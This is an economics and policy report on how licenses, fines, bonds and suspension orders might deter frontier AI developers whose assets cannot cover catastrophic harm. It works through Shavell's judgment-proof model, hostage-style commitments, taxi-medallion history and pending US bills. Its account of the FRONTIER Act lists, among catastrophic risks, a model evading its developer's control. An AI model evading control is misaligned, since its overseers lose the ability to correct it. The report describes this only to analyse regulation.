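# Licenses, Compute Access and Government Contracts as Stakes for AI Developers That Cannot Pay for the Harm They Might Cause

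## Why a developer's assets limit what the threat of damages can do

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People injured by such a company can in principle sue it for damages, which is money to compensate for their loss, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to prevent the injury. That reason weakens once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. A government or a supplier could threaten to take other things from a developer, such as its license to operate (where the law requires one), its access to chips and cloud capacity, or its government business. It is much less clear whether those threats would work better.

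In this report, a stake is anything of value that a developer loses if it breaks a commitment, and the holder is whoever can take the stake away. A hostage is a stake that a developer deliberately puts in a holder's power so that others will believe its promise. Economists borrowed the word from the old practice of rulers handing over relatives to guarantee a treaty.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Some reserve the term for people who own nothing, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied it to anyone who cannot pay the full amount. The wider sense is the one that matters for AI, because even a company worth a trillion dollars could not pay in full for a large enough disaster.

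Limited liability adds to the problem because a company's shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not owe the company's debts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists it as a Delaware corporation, and Google and Amazon are among its largest shareholders, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17 per cent after record Wall Street listing* (2026). If Anthropic owed more than it had, the people it had harmed would ordinarily have no claim on Google's money, though courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a shareholder liable. The monetary ceiling is the most that a fine, a forfeited bond or a damages award can take from a company's owners.

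### How the ceiling weakens care

Shavell's model has an injurer who can make an accident less likely by taking care. Let x be the cost of that care, p(x) the probability of an accident, H the harm if one happens, and A the assets a court can reach. The probability falls as x rises, and each further dollar of care achieves less than the one before. What society wants is the x that minimizes

x + p(x) × H,

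the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar.

Now suppose the law imposes strict liability, so that the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It cannot pay more than it has. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it looks only at average outcomes, it minimizes

x + p(x) × min(H, A).

When an injurer's assets are smaller than the harm it might cause, an extra dollar spent on care can reduce its expected payment by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the injurer takes too little care. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell proves that care rises with assets, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

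The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x), where x is the developer's spending on safety in billions of dollars. The chance is 1% if the developer spends nothing, and it falls by almost two-thirds with each billion spent. Let the harm H be $5,000 billion and the developer's assets A be $500 billion. Society's best level of care minimizes x + 50e^(−x), which gives x = ln 50, or about $3.9 billion, and leaves a 0.02% chance of catastrophe. The developer minimizes x + 5e^(−x), so it spends ln 5, or about $1.6 billion, and leaves a 0.2% chance, which is ten times higher. It spends $2.3 billion less than is best for society, and the expected harm rises from $1 billion to $10 billion.

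The gap is tenfold partly because of the curve's convenient shape. A different curve would give a different multiple, but the gap would run in the same direction.

Low assets also distort the decision whether to go ahead. The developer in the example expects to bear $2.6 billion, which is $1.6 billion for care plus an expected loss of $1 billion from a 0.2% chance of losing $500 billion. It would therefore launch a product worth $3 billion to it, although the cost to society is $4.9 billion even with the best possible care. Shavell's own example was an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

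Damages work better under the negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if its care fell below a legal standard. Meeting the standard removes the whole liability rather than just making it less likely, so the incentive to take care is stronger. With the same invented numbers and a standard set at $3.9 billion of care, the developer would still rather take less care and bear $2.6 billion. But it would comply once its reachable assets passed about $1.8 trillion, so damages can work even when a developer could not pay for the full $5 trillion harm. However, a court has to know what the right standard is. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence law would require only well-established safety practices, at a time when nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. The stronger incentive would then lead developers to meet a standard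 that is too low.

Later models complicate the result that care is too low. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, point out that Shavell's injurer can change only the probability of an accident. They also study injurers who can reduce the harm, and who in effect choose whether to be judgment-proof. If precaution affects only the size of the harm, the injurer either takes the best level of precaution and stays solvent, or takes none, because reducing the harm saves it nothing if it would still lose everything. An injurer that can reduce the probability and the harm separately may neglect reducing the harm and then spend too much on preventing accidents, because an accident would cost it so much.

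They also credit Beard (1990) with showing that an injurer may take too much care when it pays for that care with money that victims would otherwise collect, because the victims then bear part of the expense. This last exception looks negligible for an AI catastrophe. In the example above, with a 0.2% chance of disaster, victims would in effect fund about a fifth of a cent of each dollar of care. The point about the size of the harm seems far more serious, because a developer with $500 billion has no financial reason to turn a $5 trillion disaster into a $1 trillion one, say by keeping the means to switch a model off quickly.

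### What the leading developers could pay

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so its market value is public. It reached roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That figure appears to count only shares already issued. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put the value on the first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion on that basis and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which includes stock options and similar rights to future shares. At the same ratio, the fully diluted value in December would be near $2.3 trillion.

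OpenAI is still private, and the evidence for its value is weaker. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* cites one unnamed source for the valuation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the same November round, also cites unnamed people, and OpenAI declined to comment. The March round had valued the company at $852 billion.

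No court could collect sums like these in cash. Market value is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and a catastrophe blamed on the company would presumably destroy much of it long before a trial ended. Market value can also change a great deal without a catastrophe. Anthropic's shares rose from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to $122.18 eight days later.

Anthropic's cash is a more certain figure than its market value. The Irish Times put it at about $230 billion after the listing, but Anthropic has other uses for that money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported $6.2 billion of debt and signed commitments to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. In a bankruptcy, lenders, landlords and cloud suppliers would file claims alongside the victims. The $500 billion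 in the worked example lies between the cash and the market value, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) compares the harm AI might cause to two past disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Friedman argues that someone could use an AI system to spread a worse virus or to damage infrastructure on a larger scale than the hurricane did, though he does not offer either figure as a forecast. Anthropic could pay for damage on Katrina's scale out of cash, at least this year, so the threat of damages remains mostly effective for disasters of that size. But OpenAI and Anthropic together, even at full market value and with no other creditors, could cover less than a fifth of the American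 losses from the pandemic.

Weil adds that the limit on damages may be lower than the developer's assets, because the courts may no longer function after a sufficiently bad catastrophe, in which case the developer would pay nothing.

### Attempts to fix the problem with money

Weil nonetheless favors liability, and would get around the limit set by a developer's assets by collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, recruits participants by deception and injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each. If a jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would award that amount as punitive damages, on top of compensation for the injuries, which comes to $20 million for each injured participant. A large developer can pay $2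 billion.

This is a clever answer to the problem that developers may be unable to pay. But it depends on near misses, and Weil concedes that it works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to be preceded by them. American courts also generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss. In Weil's example, the award would be 200 times the loss.

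Friedman would instead increase the amount available for damages. If one developer caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, all the other frontier developers would cover the excess, each in proportion to its own riskiness. This would give them a motive to watch one another. The pool would be larger than any single company's assets, but a pandemic-sized loss could still exhaust it.

Insurance is the usual remedy, but Shavell shows why companies will not buy enough of it voluntarily. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Requiring insurance by law fixes this only if insurers can observe how careful a customer is and set the price accordingly. If they cannot, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets.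 Insurers today probably cannot judge the care that goes into training a frontier model as they judge a sprinkler system, although Weil hopes that having to persuade an underwriter would itself slow reckless developers.

### Promises and hostages

The threat of damages is one way to make a promise of good behavior believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's real advantages, since nobody would lend to or contract with a party that could break its word without penalty. A judgment-proof developer has lost some of that advantage, because its promises are believable for small harms but much less so for the largest ones, which it could not pay for.

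A hostage, meaning something a party loses if it breaks its promise, can make the promise believable again. Oliver Williamson applied this idea to ordinary commerce in *Credible Commitments* (1983), using franchises as one example. A restaurant chain may require a franchisee to lease its premises from the chain on short terms. If the franchisee cuts corners, the chain ends the lease, and the franchisee loses whatever it invested in the site. No court has to measure the damage to the brand. The franchisee's promise of good food is believable because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, provided that the chain can be trusted not to end leases for no reason.

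Others should believe a promise when q × L is greater than G, where G is the promiser's gain from breaking it, q is the probability that the holder of the stake catches the breach, and L is the value of the stake the promiser then loses. This condition does not depend on the harm H. The holder can take the stake as soon as it finds the breach, while the developer is still solvent and before anyone has come to harm. In the worked example, skimping on care leaves the developer better off by about $1.4 billion, after allowing for its greater risk of losing $500 billion. An inspector who caught every lapse could prevent the skimping by holding a bond of $1.5 billion, and one who caught only one lapse in ten would still need only about $14 billion.

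So a developer's limited assets are less of an obstacle to a penalty for breaking a rule than to damages for a catastrophe. They still matter when the gain from cheating is large or the chance of detection is small, and either could be true for AI. Friedman describes plausibly enormous advantages for whoever first brings a highly capable system to market. If a developer could gain $300 billion by skipping a promised safety test, and expected a 25% chance of being caught, it would have to stand to lose more than $1.2 trillion to be deterred, which is about what OpenAI is worth.

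A developer that cannot pay for the harm it might cause cannot post a bond that large either. A license might put more at risk, since a company without one may be unable to do business, and Shavell listed prison among the remedies for people who don't have enough money to pay. But bankruptcy already wipes out the shareholders, and it is unclear what more a regulator could take from them. It is therefore an open question whether losing something other than money can hurt the people who own and run a developer more than the largest damages it could pay.

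## Whether losing a license can cost more than paying damages

Losing a license cannot cost shareholders more money than paying ruinous damages. They can lose no more than their shares are worth, and that value already includes the right to operate. Losing the license usually costs them less, because a company that has to close can still sell what it owns. If licenses deter better than damages do, the reason must be something other than shareholders' financial losses.

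### What the owners lose

A developer's continuation value, V, is what it is worth to its owners if it keeps operating. Its salvage value, S, is what they could still get for its chips, cash, contracts and intellectual property if it had to stop. Revoking its license costs the owners V − S, while damages large enough to ruin the company cost them all of V.

A hypothetical developer has no debts, a V of $1,000 billion and an S of $400 billion. Revocation costs its owners $600 billion, and damages can cost them up to $1,000 billion. If a regulator revoked the license and victims also won ruinous damages, the owners would still lose only $1,000 billion, but the revocation would leave the victims with less. While the company keeps operating, a bankruptcy court can give the victims its shares, which are worth $1,000 billion if the accident has not hurt the business. If the regulator revokes the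 license first, the victims can collect only $400 billion.

Debt narrows the gap between the two penalties. Suppose the same company owes its lenders 400, so its shares are worth 600. After a revocation, the lenders take the remaining 400 and the owners get nothing, just as they would after ruinous damages. Borrowing can therefore make revocation cost the owners as much as damages would, but not more.

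The salvage value of a real developer is hard to guess. Anthropic's signed commitments for computing power and infrastructure are about four times its reported cash. If it had to close and its suppliers enforced those contracts, its owners might salvage nothing. But they might salvage a great deal if the company could resell the computing capacity and sell its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rival that still had a license.

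### When the penalty arrives

A developer pays damages only after harm has occurred and a court has attributed it to the developer, but it can lose a license for breaking a rule even if no one has been harmed.

Suppose the developer in the example skips a required safety test, and skipping it leads to a disaster 1% of the time. The owners' expected loss from ruinous damages is then 1% of 1,000, or 10. If a regulator detects 30% of skipped tests and revokes the license each time, their expected loss from revocation is 30% of 600, or 180. The expected loss from revocation is larger because revocation is thirty times as likely, even though the owners lose less when it happens.

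This comparison overstates the advantage of licenses, because a government can also fine a company for skipping a test. A fine of 1,000 with the same detection rate would create an expected loss of 300. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell 2003) explains why fines for acts work on parties with limited assets. If an act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, a fine of $100 that is certain to be imposed discourages it just as well as liability for the full $1,000. The party then needs only $100 in assets, the amount of the expected harm, for the fine to deter it.

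That supports the use of fines on AI developers. In the previous section's example, the expected harm from a developer that took no care was $50 billion. A regulator that caught only 30% of offenders would have to set the fine at about $167 billion to make up for those it missed. Anthropic could pay that from its reported cash.

The right fine is hard to work out. Shavell points out that an authority applying strict liability after an accident needs to know only how much harm occurred. To set a fine for the act itself, it also needs to know the probability of harm, which it can't observe. Reasonable people could differ by a factor of a hundred over how much skipping one test increases the danger from a model.

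A regulator that revokes licenses doesn't have to make this estimate, but only because revocation imposes the same loss for a grave breach as for a trivial one. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) mentions an old objection to using the maximum penalty for everything, which it traces to the economist George Stigler. If a thief faces execution for taking $10, he might as well take $10,000. Likewise, a developer that had already committed one breach serious enough for revocation would have nothing more to lose by committing others. A regulator could avoid this by suspending licenses for longer after worse breaches, but it would then have to decide how serious each breach was.

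### What a fine on breach cannot take

So a fine for breaking the rule has the same timing advantage as revocation, and in the example its maximum is higher. A license still adds something when revoking it would take something from the company or its managers that a fine could not.

One such part is value that a company can lose but cannot turn into cash. The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars. Most of the 1,000 in the example is the prospect of future profits. To pay a fine that large, the developer would have to borrow or sell new shares, and investors might well refuse, since they would know less than the company about how bad the breach was and how many of its researchers were about to leave. If the developer could raise only 300, the expected loss from the largest collectible fine would be 90, half the expected loss from revocation.

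| Penalty | Loss to owners if it comes | Chance that it comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous damages after a disaster | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Fine on breach, limited to the cash the company can raise | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| License revoked on breach | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Fine on breach equal to the company's whole value | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| License revoked on breach, plus a fine equal to the salvage value | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

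If a developer lacks the cash to pay a fine, a government could take shares in it instead. The advantage of revoking a license over imposing a fine is therefore practical, and a law that allowed payment in shares would remove most of it.

Fines may also be limited for reasons unrelated to how much a company can raise. Dickens and colleagues studied a similar puzzle about employees. In their model, a worker gains 1 by shirking and is caught with probability p. A bond of at least 1/p, forfeited if the worker is caught, makes honest work the better choice. An employer who can demand a large enough bond therefore never needs to spend money on monitoring. In practice, employers rarely ask for bonds, and they do spend money on monitoring. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors.

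They think lack of cash explains little of this, since employers don't take even the money that new workers do have. They find it more plausible that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. Similar constraints could apply to penalties for AI developers. Courts and legislatures might be reluctant to fine a company several hundred billion dollars for skipping a test, even if it could easily pay, and yet accept that it should lose its permission to operate. Employers already dismiss people for offenses for which they could never collect a year's salary. But courts and legislatures might also become reluctant to revoke a license once everyone understood that doing so would destroy a similar amount of money.

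### What founders and managers lose

Managers, not shareholders, decide whether to skip a safety test, and they may care about things other than the share price. Let B stand for the private value of control, meaning the value founders and managers place on influence, status, a mission or any other benefit of running the company that nobody can sell or seize.

Suppose a founder owns 2% of the developer in the example and would give up 50 to keep running it. If the developer is fined 600, she loses 12, her share of the fine. If its license is revoked, shareholders lose the same 600, but she also loses her position, which she values at 50. Her total loss from revocation is therefore 62, about five times her loss from the fine.

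Ruinous damages are a closer comparison. They would cost her 20 in shares, and she would lose the other 50 as well if the company's new owners dismissed her. Her total loss would then be 70, compared with 62 from revocation. Revocation is worse only if she could expect to keep her job through a bankruptcy, as managers sometimes do. So B does not straightforwardly lift the penalty above the monetary ceiling either, because it does so only for managers who could keep their jobs through a bankruptcy but would lose them if the company closed.

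A strong attachment to the company does not necessarily make its managers more careful. A founder who believes that the world will go badly unless her company builds the most powerful systems first has more to lose from a revocation, but also more to gain from any breach that puts the company ahead. If her attachment to the mission raises both stakes by the same amount, and the regulator misses some breaches, the threat of revocation deters her less than it would somebody who only wants to be rich.

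Governments can fine individuals too, but individuals run out of money sooner than companies do. In *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, Pommey (2026) asks who inside a firm should pay a fine after an accident, and shows that the answer matters if the manager might be unable to pay. Otherwise, as earlier economists had argued, the owner and the manager can undo any division of the fine by adjusting the manager's pay. When the manager's share may go unpaid, the firm as a whole expects to pay less and takes less care. A regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should therefore fine only the owner, at least where the owner has most of the bargaining power. If two partners run the firm together, a nearly equal split works best, because otherwise they will route the profits to whichever of them faces the smaller fine.

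His model covers only fines imposed after harm, not licenses. But the trick he describes depends on moving money between people, and B is not money, so a founder can't arrange for somebody else to bear the loss of her position. An order barring her from running any AI developer would also take B from her, without closing the company. If the regulator wants to threaten B, that seems a better-aimed penalty than revoking the license.

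### Money first

The economic case against relying on revocation is that it destroys value that a fine would transfer. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argued that a state using both fines and non-monetary penalties, mainly prison, should raise the fine as far as it will go before adding the other penalty. This is because a fine moves money from one party to another, while prison costs money to run, stops people from working and makes them miserable. In a numerical example from his later book, a court sentences a person with $30,000 in assets to a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. The court could deter the same people more cheaply by taking all $30,000 and imposing perhaps one year.

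Shavell argues that non-monetary penalties are worth their cost when monetary penalties alone would deter too little. Monetary penalties are more likely to fall short if the offender has few assets relative to the penalty needed, will probably escape detection, or stands to gain a lot, and the shortfall matters more if the expected harm is large. A frontier developer might meet all these conditions, so the argument seems at first to support adding the loss of a license to the largest possible fine.

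However, his examples of non-monetary penalties are things like prison, confinement at home and public shaming. A bankrupt person still has years of freedom to lose, whereas revoking a license mostly takes the same wealth that a fine takes. In the example, once a fine has taken all 1,000, the owners have nothing left to lose from revocation except B. Yet revocation is as wasteful as prison, because it destroys 600 that would have gone to somebody, and customers lose a service they were using. If the rule of money first is followed strictly, the threat of revocation adds little deterrence unless the government can't collect the money.

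Shavell allows an exception where a non-monetary penalty costs less to impose than a fine. A day or two in jail might deter a wealthy person as well as a $10,000 fine, and cost the state less than collecting the money. Similarly, a two-week license suspension might deter a developer as well as a fine it would contest in court for ten years, and cost the state less.

Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, adds that a court with perfect information would never impose such a penalty. It would threaten everyone the penalty could deter, and they would all behave. It would not punish people whom no available penalty could deter, because punishing them would cause a loss without preventing any harm.

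Real authorities can't tell which people a penalty would deter. In the 2003 book's example, an act does 100 of harm, and the heaviest available penalty imposes a loss of 50. Some people gain 40 from the act and others gain 70. A penalty of 40 deters the first group but punishes the second without deterring them, so it is worth having only if the first group is large enough. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a policy that deterred all but one might still fail, since that one could be enough to cause the disaster.

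### Stopping the developer

The advice to leave undeterrable offenders alone is based only on deterrence. Revocation also prevents harm by stopping the activity, which is called incapacitation. An enforceable revocation stops a reckless developer no matter how little its managers care about money, whereas a fine leaves it free to carry on. Incapacitation does not depend on V, S or B, which is the clearest advantage of a license over any payment.

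But stopping a company permanently is an expensive way to remove one risk. If, as before, a skipped test brings a 1% chance of $5 trillion in harm, revoking the license prevents $50 billion in expected harm and destroys $600 billion in value. A regulator concerned only with this one breach should therefore not revoke it. Revocation would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 12%, or if the skipped test were a sign that the developer would skip many others. Suspending the license until the developer ran the test would remove the same risk for a small fraction of the cost.

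Incapacitation also gives a government a reason to spend more on inspection. Economists often recommend catching a few offenders and punishing them heavily, because inspectors are expensive and a heavy penalty makes up for a small chance of being caught. Shavell notes that this advice needs qualifying where incapacitation matters, because an authority that catches few offenders also stops few of them. A regulator that hopes to halt a dangerous training run has to find out about it in time, however heavy the penalty.

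### Future profit as the stake

A company that could lose its license stands to lose future profits. Economists worked out how this threat operates in two settings unrelated to AI.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested that one way to stop law enforcers from taking bribes is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose something valuable if they lost their jobs. In a simplified version, an official works for two years and is offered a bribe b in each. If he accepts, the government catches and fires him with probability p. In the second year he can lose only that year's extra pay, which must therefore be at least b/p to deter him. For a bribe of $10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, this is $100,000. In the first year he needs no extra pay, because he already stands to lose the $100,000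 he expects in the second. People would pay to get such a job, so the government can recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied similar reasoning to companies whose customers can't judge quality before they buy. They assumed that no court would enforce any promise, and that if a company cheated one customer, all the others would hear of it and leave. A company in a perfectly competitive market would still always cheat, because the price only just covers its costs and it could earn as much elsewhere after losing its customers. Customers can rely on good quality only if they pay a premium above the costs that the company could recover by leaving the business, and the present value of that premium exceeds what the company could gain by cheating once.

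Suppose the premium is $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. The stream of future premiums is then worth $200 million today, so the company will cheat to gain $250 million but not to gain $150 million. A higher interest rate lowers that value and makes cheating more attractive.

High profits normally attract competitors, who cut prices until the extra profit is gone. Klein and Leffler argue that price cuts cannot have that effect here, because customers would take a lower price as a sign of lower quality. Companies instead compete by spending on things they could not resell, such as an expensive sign with the company's name or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the extra profit and also serves as the hostage, since the company loses the money if its customers leave. *The economics of franchise contracts* (Klein, 1995) describes franchises in the same terms.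 A franchise contract need not specify good performance in detail if it gives the franchisee a stream of profits worth protecting.

This implies that an AI developer's license works as a stake only to the extent that it protects profits. If competition drove those profits down to an ordinary return, and the developer could resell everything it owned for what it paid, V would equal S and revocation would cost the owners nothing. To keep the license valuable, a regulator might have to keep competitors out, as happened with bank charters, and customers would then pay more. Spending on training widens the gap between V and S, because a developer that has to close can't recover what it spent on electricity. Spending on chips widens it less, because other companies would buy them. A developer with a lot of resalable hardware can therefore pay victims more, but it loses less if its license is revoked.

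### The condition for obeying the rule

The earlier test for a believable promise, that q × L exceeds G, applies to a license too, and V, S and B show what L is. Here q is the chance that the regulator detects the breach and revokes the license. To keep the algebra simple, treat the owners and managers as one party. If they obey, they have V + B. If they break the rule, they gain G, keep V + B with probability 1 − q, and fall back to S with probability q. Obeying is at least as good when

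V + B ≥ G + (1 − q)(V + B) + qS,

which simplifies to

G ≤ q × (V − S + B).

In the example, q is 30% and B is 100, so the right-hand side is 30% of 700, or 210. Revocation therefore deters a breach worth 200 to the developer but not one worth 250. If the regulator could also confiscate the gain whenever it caught the developer, the limit would rise to 300, because the developer would keep G only 70% of the time.

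Klein and Leffler's condition is the special case in which detection is certain and B is zero, since they assume that managers care only about wealth, not honesty for its own sake. Real managers presumably place some value on honesty, so the condition may understate how many would obey. It may also overstate the number, because people about to skip a test tend to think they won't be caught.

### When there is too little future left to lose

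The condition fails if the breach is valuable enough. Suppose a developer thinks skipping a test would give it an extra 10% chance of winning a market worth 5,000. Then G is 500, and the regulator would need to catch at least 71% of breaches to deter it. Klein and Leffler find a similar limit for ordinary companies. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price will keep a company honest as long as cheating would not let it expand its output by more than twenty times. They call that a very reasonable assumption. It is reasonable for hamburgers, but less obviously so for software that a company can copy at almost no cost.

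Economists call a related failure the last-period problem. If a company and its customers both know when it will make its last sale, no premium can keep the company honest in that sale, because it has no later sales to lose. Customers will therefore pay only for minimum quality. The company then has no future premium to lose by cheating on the sale before that, so it would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. An AI developer would be in its last period if it expected its next system to make it so rich or powerful that it would never again need a regulator's permission.

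Nobody knows when such a last period would come, if it ever does. Klein and Leffler observe that the incentive to maintain quality fails only if everyone knows the date. If customers know merely that companies do not last forever, they will occasionally deal with one in its last period and get cheated, but on average they can still gain by paying for quality. That risk is tolerable when the loss is a bad meal, but much less so if the breach in the last period causes the catastrophe. The developer will also probably see that period coming before its regulator does.

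The threat of revocation weakens even if a developer is not certain of winning everything. In the example, revocation takes 600, which is the value of 30 a year forever at 5% interest. Suppose the owners think there is a 20% chance each year that the license will stop mattering. Revocation would then take only the profits they expect before that happens, which are worth about 30 divided by 0.25 (5% plus 20%), or 120. With a 30% chance of detection, and leaving B aside, the threat now deters only breaches worth less than 36.

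A more familiar problem is that the owners of a company close to insolvency have too little to lose. If the developer in the example owes 950, its shares are worth only 50, and that is the most any penalty can take from the owners. Suppose a breach would leave the company worth either 1,200 or 800, with equal chances. The company gains nothing on average, but the owners end up with either 250 or zero, an average of 125, because the lenders bear most of the loss if the gamble fails. Even with a 30% chance that the regulator catches them and revokes the license, the owners can expect 87.5, which is more than the 50 they have if they obey. Fines and damages would also fail to deter them.

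### How New York's taxi owners protected their licenses

Owners can deliberately create this situation by borrowing against the license itself. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with the example of New York City's taxis. Accidents involving taxis and livery cars there rose by 41% in the 1990s. Each taxi needed a medallion, a permit worth about $275,000 at the time, so injured people should have had something to collect. But most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance, and owners often used their medallions as collateral for loans. When a victim tried to seize a medallion, the lenders usually had first claim on nearly all its value. Owners of large fleets also divided them among many small companies with two or three medallions each. A man permanently disabled in a 1992 accident won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000.

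They explain the financial side with a $300 taxi medallion that will earn its owner $200 in cash. The taxi has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the owner borrows the $300 and gives the lender first claim on the medallion, the lender takes no risk and charges no interest. After an accident, the lender gets the medallion, the victim gets the $200, and the owner gets nothing. The owner's expected profit is 90% of $200, or $180. If the victim had first claim instead, the lender would lose everything in an accident and would ask for about $333 back, which would reduce the owner's expected profit to $150. Pledging the medallion therefore transfers an average of $30 from victims to the owner.

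An owner can go further by borrowing more than he needs and taking the money out of the company. In the extreme, the debts exceed the most the business could ever be worth, and victims collect nothing. Paying victims before lenders stops the excessive borrowing, but lenders then charge more interest for the extra risk, which leaves the owner with less to lose and so less reason to drive carefully. Che and Spier therefore prefer to pay secured lenders first up to a fixed limit and rank any further borrowing behind the victims.

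After a public outcry, the city raised its fines and insurance requirements and made taxi licenses easier to revoke. Revocation has one advantage over a lawsuit here, since a lender's claim does not stop the city from canceling a permit. But if an owner has borrowed the full value of the business and spent the money, the lender bears the financial loss from revocation instead of the owner. The lender might respond by insisting on careful drivers, or it might just charge more interest, which would weaken the owner's incentive in the same way as before.

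A license for AI developers would therefore be a better stake if the law barred its holder from pledging it as collateral or selling it when revocation looked likely. Those bans would not be enough on their own, because lenders to a company with a single business in effect lend against its license even if the contract doesn't mention it. A limit on the company's total debt would address this more directly. Splitting the company, as the fleet owners did, could also weaken the stake. Pommey cites evidence that large firms leave risky manufacturing to small ones with few assets, and a developer could likewise put its riskiest training runs in a subsidiary with its own license. Losing that license would do the group little harm unless the regulator also refused to license its other companies.

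## How an operating license or a suspension order would work in law

No federal law requires a license to train or release a frontier model, so an American regulator has nothing to revoke. On December 2, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Several bills would give the federal government some power to stop a developer, and the European Union already has such a power. These powers differ so much that losing permission to operate could mean anything from closing the company to taking one model off sale for six weeks.

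The law has four main ways to stop a developer from operating or selling a product. If a license is required in advance, a developer may not start until an agency agrees, and the agency can later withdraw its permission. Under an emergency order, a developer is free to operate until an official finds a danger and tells it to stop. A power of market withdrawal lets a regulator take a product off sale without stopping the developer's other work. Where a law or a customer requires a certificate, the certifier can stop sales by withdrawing it.

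### A license required in advance

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed licenses for both releasing and developing frontier models. A license for release would not cover a model that is stolen before release or causes harm inside the company. A license for training would cover those cases, but the agency would have to decide before anybody knew what the model could do, so it would mostly judge the developer's security and plans.

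The bill in Congress that comes closest to licensing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a mandatory testing program in the Department of Energy for developers above a computing threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer could deploy a system only if it complied. The bill sets the fine for not complying at a minimum of $1 million a day. But complying means taking part in the program, which is a much weaker condition than passing its tests. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which might include licensing. Congress has not passed the bill.

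An agency also usually could not revoke a license immediately. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. The exceptions are willful breaches and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

The chance to comply weakens deterrence. In the previous section's example, a regulator caught 30% of skipped tests and each revocation cost the owners $600 billion. If the developer could keep its license by running the test late, at a cost of $1 billion, its expected loss from skipping would fall from $180 billion to $0.3 billion. The threat of revocation would then deter only breaches that the regulator could prove were willful, or that were dangerous enough to fit the safety exception.

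The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, would require large AI developers to file an annual disclosure statement and pay a fee in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The requirement resembles a license, but officials would have no power to refuse a properly completed statement, and the fine for having none would be $10,000 a day. Only the independent verification organizations that assess the developers would need a true license. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's license if, for example, models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe.

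### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as help with building a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

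The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and it applies the word to the risk rather than to the harm. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act against a model that is risky today even if any harm were years away. A court might well read the power more narrowly.

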